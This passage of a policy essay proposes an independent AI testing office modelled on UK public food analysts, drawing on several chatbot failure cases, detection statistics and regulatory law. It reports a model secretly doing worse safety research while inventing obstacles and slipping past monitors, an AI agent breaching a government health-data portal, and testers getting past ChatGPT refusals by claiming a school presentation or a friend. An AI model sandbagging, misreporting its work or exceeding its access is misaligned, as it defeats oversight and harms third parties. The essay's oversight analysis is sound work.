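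The office would also have needed to think of testing for flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, already discouraged sycophancy, so an office that checked chatbots against their developers' own rules would have had sycophancy on its list of things to test before OpenAI had a test for it.

Complaints came so quickly partly because the fault was widespread and entertaining, the kind that social media exposes best. Slower trends can show up there too. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support. The number of these posts grew substantially after GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, and the analysis found that someone could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. The posts don't show how many people used ChatGPT in this way or whether it harmed them, but a complaints office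 could have used the trend to decide what to test.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

A fault that affects only some users takes much longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The bugs affected quality more than safety, but they are among the best documented failures in any commercial AI product.

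The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. The third was an error in the software that helps choose each word, and it meant the same prompt could work perfectly once and fail the next time.

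Users noticed the problem first, and some complained in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it began investigating only in late August. It fixed the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, though the fix took longer to reach some other services. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident resolved on 17 September.

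The company's evaluations missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scored only the final result could still record a pass. The scores also varied a good deal by chance. Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Complaints therefore gave engineers examples they were allowed to read, which the company's own systems could not easily provide.

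Routine testing by an outsider would probably not have found the problem faster in early August. Suppose Claude normally failed 5% of an office's questions, but 25% of those that went to the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the overall failure rate would rise only to 5.16%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, the office would need to ask almost 300,000 questions before the change and as many after it. With 16% misdirected, the rate would rise to 8.2%, and about 940 questions before and 940 after would be enough, but that peak was brief.

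The number of accounts an office used would also matter. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages tended to go there too, so some people were badly affected while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message misdirected. If an office's accounts resembled theirs, one account would have had a 70% chance of avoiding the fault, but ten accounts would have had only about a 3% chance of all avoiding it.

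By contrast, a simple program could search every answer for the stray Thai characters. They should almost never appear in a reply to an English question, so a routine test could have detected that bug from a single bad answer.

### The same thing again in 2026

In spring 2026 users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

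| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | What the company's checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make replies faster | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly lower ability and much less delay |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Nothing, in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | No drop in several weeks of testing |

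Anthropic began investigating users' reports in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the faults. One reason was that some staff were not using the version that customers had. An unrelated internal experiment also made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. After the complaints, the company ran broader evaluations on the instruction to be brief, and one showed a 3% drop.

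Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published this explanation.

None of the three changes affected the API, so an outside office that tested only through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the complaints. Even in Claude Code, a 3% drop would have been hard to detect. If the tool's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, an office would need about 3,800 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if it gave both versions the same tasks. The deletion bug would have been easier to find, but only for a tester who left a session idle for more than an hour and then came back to it, as ordinary users often do.

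Anthropic says users enabled it to find and fix these problems, particularly users who sent feedback through the product or posted examples that others could reproduce. Still, the company took 34 days to reverse the first change and 15 to fix the bug. An independent office might have shortened these delays by replaying the best complaints and showing that the problem was real while the company still had trouble reproducing it.

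### Testing answers about the news

Complaints work poorly when users can't tell that an answer is wrong, which happens often with news. The largest outside test of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and judged about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

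"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. About 31% of the answers had serious sourcing faults, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Some answers still named Francis as pope after his death in April 2025.

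The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025, in which BBC journalists judged the same four assistants on 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced factual errors. The BBC's part of the later study showed some improvement.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since people who get their news from a chatbot may stop visiting a broadcaster's website. Their standard was also broad enough that an answer could fail for a poor citation even if all its facts were right, so the 20% with major inaccuracies is a better guide to how often users were misinformed. And because journalists chose the questions, the rates don't describe everything that people ask about the news.

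The companies' replies were mostly general. OpenAI responded to the February study by saying that it helps users find good journalism through summaries, quotations and clear links. OpenAI and Microsoft had both said before the larger study that they were trying to reduce invented answers, so they knew that their products make things up. The broadcasters added an error rate for one important subject, measured the same way for four competitors. None of the companies seems to have published such a rate itself.

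Planned testing was slow. The broadcasters collected answers in May and June and published the results in October, by which time the companies had updated their products. Complaints would have exposed a mistake as obvious as naming the wrong pope sooner, but most readers would have had no reason to complain about a false detail in an unfamiliar story.

### Posing as a 13-year-old

Some users are harmed by getting exactly what they asked for. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened ChatGPT accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but the researchers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. ChatGPT also wrote suicide notes for one of the invented children.

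To measure how often replies were harmful, the group sent the same 60 prompts through the API repeatedly, and its researchers judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The group had written the prompts to elicit harmful answers, so the figure doesn't show how often real teenagers receive such advice. But the conversations in the app show that a user with an ordinary account and a child's stated age could get dangerous material with very little effort.

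OpenAI replied that some conversations begin harmlessly and then turn to more sensitive subjects, and that it was working on better ways to detect distress. It did not dispute the rate in detail. Later that month, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said it had learned over time that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The campaign group's test did not measure that weakness, but OpenAI's wording suggests it had known about the problem for a while before telling the public.

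Complaints would probably have come later, because a teenager who wants a starvation diet does not complain about getting one, and a parent may see the conversation only after something has gone badly wrong.

### What the developers already knew

Developers missed only some of these faults. Anthropic lacked the evidence it needed in August 2025, and in spring 2026 it did not know that its software was deleting Claude's reasoning. But it had measured the downside of reducing Claude's default reasoning and told users about the change, though it misjudged how much they would mind. OpenAI knew about its testers' doubts about GPT-4o, but outsiders would not have known about them without the second explanation.

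An outside test is useful in each situation, but for different reasons. If the company doesn't know about a fault, the test reveals it. If staff have doubts they can't prove, an outside result might settle the argument. An office's daily flattery test might have done this at OpenAI if the office had had access to the trial version. If the company knows about the fault and has decided to tolerate it, the test mainly informs customers and regulators. Only the first case shows that the developer's own evaluations missed something, so before an office claims a discovery, it needs to know what the developer had already found.

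### Failures that neither complaints nor routine samples would catch

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company's own staff discovered the problem when they saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then gave it matched programming tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when they described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research into making models more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

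Few customers do safety research, and those who do would find it hard to tell a model that is holding back from one that can't do the work well, because in a single conversation both look like an ordinary failure. The fault appears only when somebody compares the model's results on two sets of tasks that differ in their stated purpose, and an office would be unlikely to do this without a reason to suspect a difference.

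In a sense, though, the OpenAI staff were complainants, and the matched tasks were a targeted test based on their complaint. An outside office could have run a similar test if a researcher had told it what to look for. With about 490 graded items under each description, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%, if the items were independent. Now that the behaviour is public, matched tasks could become part of the routine plan for other models.

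The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal by an OpenAI agent in June 2026 would have been even harder to find. The Australian government learned of it through disclosure in September, about three months later, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in the trade publication Information Age. Australia's prime minister described the breach's direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

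A complaints office depends on people knowing that an AI system has harmed them. Here the breached government was not the agent's user and did not know about the breach for three months. Routine sampling would also have been unlikely to find it. If an agent broke into a real website once in a million tasks, an office would have to run about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a break-in, and each one it saw would be another real breach. The office could build imitation websites, but a model might recognise them as a test. The best evidence of such a breach is in the developer's and the website's records, and someone has to look for it there and then tell the people affected.

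### Estimating what remains unseen

An office that ran both a complaints service and a routine testing programme could use the overlap in what they found to estimate how many kinds of failure it was still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that over a year complaints reveal 40 types of failure and routine tests reveal 30, and that 12 types appear on both lists. Of the 30 types that routine tests found, complaints had also found 12, or 40%. If complaints find 40% of all failures, and 40 types came from complaints, the total must be about 100:

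estimated total = (found by complaints × found by routine tests) ÷ found by both = (40 × 30) ÷ 12 = 100

The office has seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different types, so about 42 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 matches. A standard correction for small numbers gives about 97 types in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that finding a failure one way doesn't change the chance that the office will find it the other way. This is seldom true. A failure that is common and easy to recognise will both attract complaints and turn up in routine tests. The two lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimated total too low.

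Suppose there are really 140 types of failure, of which 40 are conspicuous and 100 are obscure. Complaints and routine tests each find half of the conspicuous types, while complaints find 20% of the obscure ones and routine tests 10%:

| | Number of types | Found by complaints | Found by routine tests | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
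| Total | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The office would see the same 40, 30 and 12 as before and would again estimate a total of 100. But 82 types would remain unseen, almost twice as many as it estimated. Failures that neither method can find, as the Medicare breach might have been, would add to the undercount. There could be another 100 of them and all the office's figures would stay the same.

The estimate can also be much too high. This would happen if complaints found only faults that users notice and routine tests found only faults that they don't, because the two lists would hardly overlap. In practice, an estimate that is too low is probably more dangerous, because it makes an office think its work is nearly complete. The office also has to decide what counts as one type of fault. If it records "wrong dose of paracetamol" and "wrong dose of ibuprofen" separately on one list but together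 on the other, it will miscount the overlap.

### Measuring what outside tests add

The overlap only provides an estimate of what the office has missed. To find out what the developer had missed, the office needs to know which faults the developer knew about before the office revealed its findings. Each month, the developer could encrypt a list of every fault it knew about and deposit it with the escrow service. After the office had reported its results, the two sides would open the list and compare it with them.

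Each entry on the sealed list would need an example that others could reproduce and, where possible, a failure rate. Otherwise a developer could write "may give incorrect medical advice" and claim to have known about every fault of that kind. The developer would also need some assurance that admitting a fault on the list would not automatically lead to a penalty. Without it, the developer would leave off the worst faults, and the office would look more useful than it was because it would get credit for finding faults the developer already knew about.

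Suppose the developer's list contains 30 of the 58 types of fault the office found, so 28 are new. If 16 of these came only from complaints, nine only from routine tests and three from both, then without the complaints service the office would have missed 16, and without routine tests it would have missed nine. A simple count treats a stray Thai word as equal to encouraging a suicide, so the office should publish separate figures for each level of severity. It should also record when each fault began, was discovered and was repaired, because an outside test is still useful if it finds a fault a month before the developer does.

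No developer is known to have taken part in such a comparison, so the value of outside testing has to be judged from individual cases. Famous faults and faults that companies chose to explain are overrepresented among these cases.

| Case | What the company's own checks had shown | Who noticed first | Time taken | Faster outside route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food after the 1860 Act | Little reliable evidence | Campaigners and a few analysts | Twelve years before the law provided for official sampling | Routine sampling |
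| Horsemeat, 2012–13 | Tesco had inspected the factory; other firms' test results unknown | Irish food authority | About nine months | Routine sampling; diners could not tell |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Good evaluations and a popular trial, but some testers had doubts | OpenAI's testers, then users | About three days from release | Complaints, or a daily test of flattery |
| Claude bugs, 2025 | Evaluations missed them | Users | 30 days to fix the first bug | Complaints, except perhaps for the stray characters |
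| Claude Code, 2026 | One known trade-off and two unnoticed faults | Users | 4 to 34 days for each change | Complaints, with independent replays |
| News answers, 2025 | Companies knew that chatbots invent facts, but published no comparable rate | Broadcasters | About four months from test to publication | Routine testing for errors that readers can't see |
| ChatGPT and invented teenagers, 2025 | OpenAI knew of some weak safeguards | Campaign group | Unknown | Routine testing |
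| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Monitors mostly missed it | OpenAI staff | Unknown | Probably neither, without a tip from a researcher |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Not public | Not public | About three months until the government knew | Neither |

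## Legal powers, money and independence

A test can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but only the developer can change the chatbot. An AI testing office would therefore need legal power to buy products under cover, demand records, publish results and order corrections. It would also need an income that the companies it tested could not cut off. UK food law provides most of these powers but has been much less successful at providing the money.

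### What a council does after a sample fails

If a public analyst finds undeclared peanut in a jar of sauce, the council's first job is to get the rest of the batch off the shelves. Most businesses withdraw it themselves. If one refuses, section 9 of the Food Safety Act 1990 lets an officer detain suspect food for up to 21 days, or seize it and ask a magistrate to condemn it.

The officer then deals with the cause, usually by giving advice or sending a warning letter if the fault is minor, and then taking another sample. An improvement notice under section 10 must give the business at least 14 days to comply, and ignoring it is an offence. If there is an imminent risk to health, an officer can stop a process or close the premises immediately, but must then ask a court to confirm the decision. Leaving an allergen off a label is an offence in itself, but for most other labelling faults the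 officer must serve a notice first. A business that is prosecuted can defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable precautions.

Councils rely heavily on the gentler measures. Whitworth (2026), in *UK report reveals enforcement and control trends*, reports that English councils issued 86,741 written warnings about food hygiene in the year to April 2026 and took 2,900 formal actions, about one for every 30 warnings. These figures cover hygiene work in general, most of which probably began with an inspection rather than a sample. Formal actions in England fell by 4.5%, but Barnhouse (2026), in *Local authority performance update*, a paper for the Food Standards Agency's board, reports a 1.6% rise across England, Wales and Northern Ireland, to the highest level in over ten years. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless formal action rose sharply outside England or the counting methods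 differed.

Warnings work best if businesses believe that tougher action may follow, and in some places they have little reason to believe this. More than 30 of the trading standards services that Which? surveyed reported no criminal prosecutions in 2023–24, and another 25 reported just one. Nearly a third of the prosecutions concerned illegal tobacco, vapes and alcohol.

An AI office could use a similar range of measures, but with shorter deadlines. If a chatbot gave 600 people a year dangerous advice about paracetamol, about 23 of them would receive it during a 14-day notice period. The office might therefore give the developer two days to fix a dangerous fault, and have the power to make it switch off the affected feature in the meantime. The office should specify the result it wants and let the developer choose how to achieve it. It should then test related questions too, because a developer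 could otherwise comply by making the chatbot refuse every question about medicines.

AI audits need a separate rule on publishing results. Under *The Food Safety (Sampling and Qualifications) (England) Regulations 2013*, the owner of a sample is entitled to a copy of the certificate on request, but the regulations give the public no such right. That may be adequate for a product sold by one shop, but when a chatbot has millions of users, the office should normally publish the result after giving the developer a few days to correct factual errors.

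### What EU law already allows

The European Union already has something close to a test purchase power for AI. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, its general law on checking products after they go on sale, lets national market surveillance authorities acquire samples under a cover identity and take them apart to look for evidence. The authorities can also demand documents, order a company to end a breach, and restrict or withdraw the product if it refuses. Article 74 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) extends these powers to AI and allows authorities to take samples remotely, so an inspector could open an anonymous chatbot account from their office.

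The inspector still needs a rule to test the chatbot against. The Act generally requires a chatbot to make clear that it is an AI, which would be easy to test. But its most detailed requirements apply only to "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and certain medical devices. A general chatbot that gives bad advice about a cold remedy usually falls outside that category.

This greatly limits two of the Act's most relevant provisions. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how these systems perform. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. They must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Both articles depend on what the provider notices, so they resemble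 a food manufacturer's quality control more than a public analyst's work.

Large general-purpose models come under separate rules. If one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, Article 75 gives the European Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with help from independent experts, and demand access to it, including its source code. The Commission can do this when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating risks on a very large scale. The power is for investigating particular concerns, and the Act doesn't require anyone to take regular random samples.

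Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. The complainant has no right to a test, unlike a British shopper who pays a public analyst's fee. The nearest equivalents in AI law to a public analyst's laboratory are the testing support structures that Article 84 requires the Commission to designate. They will test AI at the authorities' request, develop methods and give technical advice.

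The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, but an amendment package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 delays them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

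### What UK regulators can test

The UK has no general AI law, so what a regulator can test depends on why the product might be harmful:

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Office for Product Safety and Standards | Test physical products and the software inside them, such as a talking toy | Probably test a chatbot that exists only online |
| Ofcom, for online safety | Demand information, watch a company run a test remotely, and fine it | Act on advice that is wrong but legal, at least for adults |
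| Data protection regulator | Audit how a company uses personal data, including false statements about real people | Judge general advice about medicines |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Act against misleading claims and unfair practices, with fines of up to 10% of turnover | Set a medical standard for a chatbot's answers |
| AI Security Institute | Test advanced models in depth, often before release | Compel a company to give access or fix a fault |

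None of these bodies is clearly responsible for the paracetamol complaint, though consumer law is probably the closest fit. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets trading standards officers and the Competition and Markets Authority buy products to check that sellers obey consumer law, and this power probably extends to buying a chatbot subscription. If the company had advertised its medical answers as checked by pharmacists, the authority could act on that claim. If the company had promised nothing, the authority would have to argue that the service fell below a general standard of quality or care.

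The Competition and Markets Authority can also order a technology company to carry out a demonstration or test if it has designated that company as especially powerful in a particular market. It designated Google in search in October 2025. The decision covers the AI Overviews that appear above search results but not Google's Gemini assistant, so the two products fall under different rules even though they might give the same bad advice.

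Ofcom's powers under the Online Safety Act 2023 are strong, but they apply to a chatbot only if it searches the web, lets users share content with each other or produces pornography. In February 2026 the government announced a plan to bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. That would help with a chatbot that encourages suicide, which is a crime, but not with one that makes a mistake about a cold remedy.

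The AI Security Institute has the most relevant expertise but the least legal authority. Parliament could give it powers of its own, but keeping food law's separation of roles would be better. An existing regulator would buy samples and enforce the law, and a separate laboratory, possibly at the institute, would test the samples.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some developers now give outside evaluators access without being legally required to. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

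In November OpenAI described a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work to an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining, while a bank can't make its examiners leave.

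METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows the value and limits of inside access. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. An outside tester could not have established this from the products on sale. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so readers cannot check much of the finding themselves.

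Nine months before Anthropic's announcement, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more formal system. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an assessment of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" means roughly the most capable systems and any less than a year behind them. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers make decisions about safety.

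Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first, which they describe as the best of current practice, would be the minimum for every frontier developer. The second requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company says, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels impossible for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

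They also want audit findings to expire automatically when a product changes enough to undermine them. An AI public analyst's certificate would need a similar rule.

Under this proposal, private firms and charities would do the audits, overseen by a non-profit whose standards the government would approve. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. The paper's contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

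They regard tests of publicly available products as valuable but insufficient, and they are right about many of the most serious risks. Somebody inside the company can examine a model before release, find in the logs that an agent broke into a system, or learn that staff who tried a new version had doubts about it. An office that can only buy accounts as an ordinary customer will learn of such problems late or not at all.

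Market sampling, on the other hand, can cover a company that refuses to admit assessors, and can put the same questions to all its competitors. It also tests what customers receive. When Claude Code deteriorated in spring 2026, some of Anthropic's own staff were using a different version, and an assessor who worked with that version might have missed the faults too. The two methods would work well together. If market tests found that 1.5% of a chatbot's answers were dangerous, an embedded assessor could check whether the developer already knew and why the problem had not been fixed.

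### Applying regulation 6 to AI evaluators

Regulation 6 of the 2013 regulations bars the directors, owners, partners and employees of a food business from acting as public analyst for the area where the business is. This protects the firm's local rivals as well as its customers. The regulation also forbids these people to analyse any sample they know came from the business.

Regulation 6 doesn't cover fees or contracts. A laboratory that earned most of its private income from one sauce manufacturer could test that manufacturer's sauce for the council without breaching the regulation, although the accreditation standard requires laboratories to manage threats to their impartiality. The omission matters less for food than it would for AI, because the council pays for the official test and can buy a jar without the manufacturer's permission.

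AI evaluators often depend on developers in ways that the regulation would not catch:

| Connection with the developer | Would regulation 6 bar it? | A better rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator works for the company or owns it | Yes | Bar it nationally, since chatbots don't have a local area |
| The company pays the evaluator's fee | No | The office pays and chooses the evaluator |
| The company provides free computing credits | No | The office buys its own, or the law requires equal access for all approved evaluators |
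| The company can withdraw access | No | A legal right of access for the length of the investigation |
| The evaluator hopes to work for the company | No | A waiting period before changing sides |

METR's staff at Anthropic would satisfy a literal version of regulation 6, because they have an employee's access without being employees. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has used free model access and computing credits. This is better than taking a fee, but it still lets a developer make an unwelcome evaluator's work slower and more expensive.

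Financial dependence can influence an evaluator even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a laboratory earns £1.2 million of its £2 million income from one developer. Its director knows that a harsh report could put 60% of the staff out of work, and may choose a slightly easier test without deciding to be dishonest. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for leniency. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an urgent search for alternatives to payment by the audited company.

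### How the UK ran short of analysts

Independence from food companies did not protect public analysts from shortages of public money. The UK had 34 public analyst laboratories in 1993 and 15 by 2022. For Great Britain alone, the Food Standards Agency's *Feed and food official laboratories*, an undated list of the laboratories that do enforcement work, includes nine with a public analyst, five in England and Wales and four in Scotland. The number of analysts has fallen even faster, from about 80 in 1993 to fewer than 20 qualified in the UK today, according to *Annual science update to the FSA Board* (Pierce, 2026).

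The main cause was how the laboratories earned their money. The Food Standards Agency's *Public Analyst Official Laboratory System* (2022) explains that most of their funding came from councils, which paid to have samples tested. When councils cut back, the laboratories lost income but still had to maintain their instruments and expertise. The agency's *Update on GB Official Laboratories Capability Building* (2023) shows that the number of non-microbiological samples in England, Wales and Northern Ireland fell from 28,865 in 2013–14 to 10,398 in 2019, a drop of 64%. A laboratory whose costs were all fixed would have to charge 2.8 times as much per sample to make up for such a drop, which would give councils another reason to send fewer.

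Matters got worse in 2016–17, when the FSA ended a national programme that helped pay for councils' sampling. Its spending on the programme had peaked at £2.2 million in 2013–14. The FSA stopped the funding because it considered the programme complicated and poor value, and many councils struggled to replace the money.

Specialist skills can disappear when a single laboratory closes. Food Safety News (2019) reported the planned closure of Worcestershire's laboratory, which had operated since 1877 and was the only one in the UK accredited to screen Chinese rice for genetic modification. A new laboratory can't quickly replace such expertise, partly because people hesitate to train for a shrinking profession. One laboratory company told the Food Standards Agency that potential candidates it spoke to were worried about the lack of posts, the long decline of the service and the workload of those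 who remained, rather than the effort of qualifying.

Some councils have almost stopped sampling food, and the law has not prevented this. Food Safety News' *FSA research confirms sampling decline* (2021) reports that some had no sampling policy, although they knew that the official Code required one. In the latest figures from Barnhouse, 47 English councils took no food hygiene samples, down from 65 a year earlier. The total number of hygiene samples rose by 1.9%, after falling 14% the year before. Meanwhile, complaints about food and the hygiene of premises rose by 5%, to over 64,000.

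The FSA could not give its board reliable national figures for England or Northern Ireland on food standards, which include composition and labelling. Councils had started using a new reporting system, and almost all the detailed returns failed the first automatic checks. An AI office that relied on many separate bodies to collect its data could easily have the same problem.

Central funding seems to have stopped the closures. The FSA obtained an extra £2.1 million a year from 2022, roughly doubling its budget for this work, and chose to fill particular gaps in the existing laboratories' capabilities. It had rejected a single national laboratory because of the cost and delay (the Netherlands took 14 years to centralise its system). It had also rejected greater reliance on private companies because they might offer only profitable tests. England and Wales had five public analyst laboratories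 in 2022, and the FSA still lists five. In 2025–26 the agency gave laboratories £317,000 in grants and spent £72,000 on training, and eight students took the qualifying exams in 2025. The FSA plans to review whether the current model is sustainable.

AI testing should therefore not depend on councils. Of the 187 services in the Which? survey, 101 had eight or fewer staff, a level that Audit Scotland had judged too low to meet all accepted minimum standards. A national office with a fixed core budget would also avoid the spiral of fewer tests and higher prices.

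### Taxes, levies and fees

Taxpayers could fund the office directly. This would keep developers' money out of it, but a minister could cut the budget to save money or to attract an AI company to Britain.

Charging a fee for each test would cause more serious problems. If developers paid and chose their own tester, they would favour a lenient one. If they paid only when a product failed, the office would gain from finding failures. Charging complainants would discourage the people the office most needed to hear from. It could still let a charity or business pay for an extra test, as food purchasers can.

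A compulsory levy on large developers is probably the best main source of funding. The amount would be tied to their UK revenue and fixed in law for several years, so a company could not reduce its payment by complaining about a bad result. Ofcom already recovers the cost of online safety regulation in a similar way, from companies with worldwide revenue of at least £250 million from the services it regulates. Taxes could fund the first two years, while the office proved that its methods worked.

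The cost of a small office depends mainly on staff. Suppose it covers six chatbots and runs 3,000 routine conversations with each of them every quarter, enough for a 95% chance of finding a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000. It also investigates 100 complaints a year and repeats each one 300 times. That makes 102,000 conversations:

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at £75,000 each, including pensions and office costs | £1,500,000 |
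| Legal work | Orders, appeals and advice | £300,000 |
| Storage and escrow | Secure records and sealed evidence, but no large models kept running | £200,000 |
| Second analyses | 10 disputes at £20,000 each | £200,000 |
| Accreditation and training | A few test methods to begin with | £100,000 |
| Expert graders | 1,500 hours at £60 an hour | £90,000 |
| Accounts and computing | 120 accounts at £20 a month, and about 20p a conversation | £50,000 |
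| Contingency | 15% of the above | £366,000 |
| Total | | £2,806,000 |

The costs are guesses, but the workload is feasible. Typing the conversations by hand, at three minutes each, would take 5,100 hours, or about a year's work for three people. The experts would have time to judge 30,000 answers. Testing long conversations and AI agents would take much longer. Doubling the staff would raise the total cost to about £4.5 million.

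The FSA's surveillance of food in shops cost an average of £558,000 a year from 2020 to 2023. If the 2025–26 survey of 845 products cost the same, that was about £660 per product. The AI office would spend about £28 per conversation, but it would need many conversations to learn as much as a chemist can from one food sample.

### Objections from taxpayers and developers

Nobody has shown that such an office would prevent any harm, which is a good reason to start with a pilot of two or three products. The cost is modest, though. British transport planners value preventing one road death at over £2 million, so by that standard an office costing £2.8 million would justify its cost if it prevented two deaths a year.

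Developers could also say that they, the AI Security Institute and embedded assessors already do this testing. The Food Industry Intelligence Network, a group of food businesses, likewise carries out more than 50,000 authenticity tests a year, about five times the number of non-microbiological samples that councils took in 2019. The Food Standards Agency takes this as a reason to avoid repeating industry's work, but it still pays for its own surveys. An AI office could also keep paying for its own tests but spend less on the subjects that developers tested well, if they shared their results and it could verify a sample of them.

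Confidentiality is a weak objection to test purchases, since the tester sees only what any customer can see. Demands for records raise a stronger objection, because a system's standing instructions may reveal how to get around its safeguards and its logs contain private conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some of the auditors see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict agreements. The office could do the same but should not let the developer make the final decision on redactions. An independent judge or the referee could settle any disagreement within a few days, and the published report should state how much of the evidence is missing.

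Small companies have the best case for special treatment. A firm with four employees can't keep every old version of its app ready to run or answer a long demand for documents within two days. The levy should exempt it, but it should still be tested, because a small app for people with eating disorders could do more harm per user than a popular general chatbot. Testing costs the firm nothing if the office buys an ordinary account. If a test finds a fault, the office should first check whether it came from the large developer whose model the firm uses. It can then start by explaining what went wrong and testing again, as a council usually does with a small shop.
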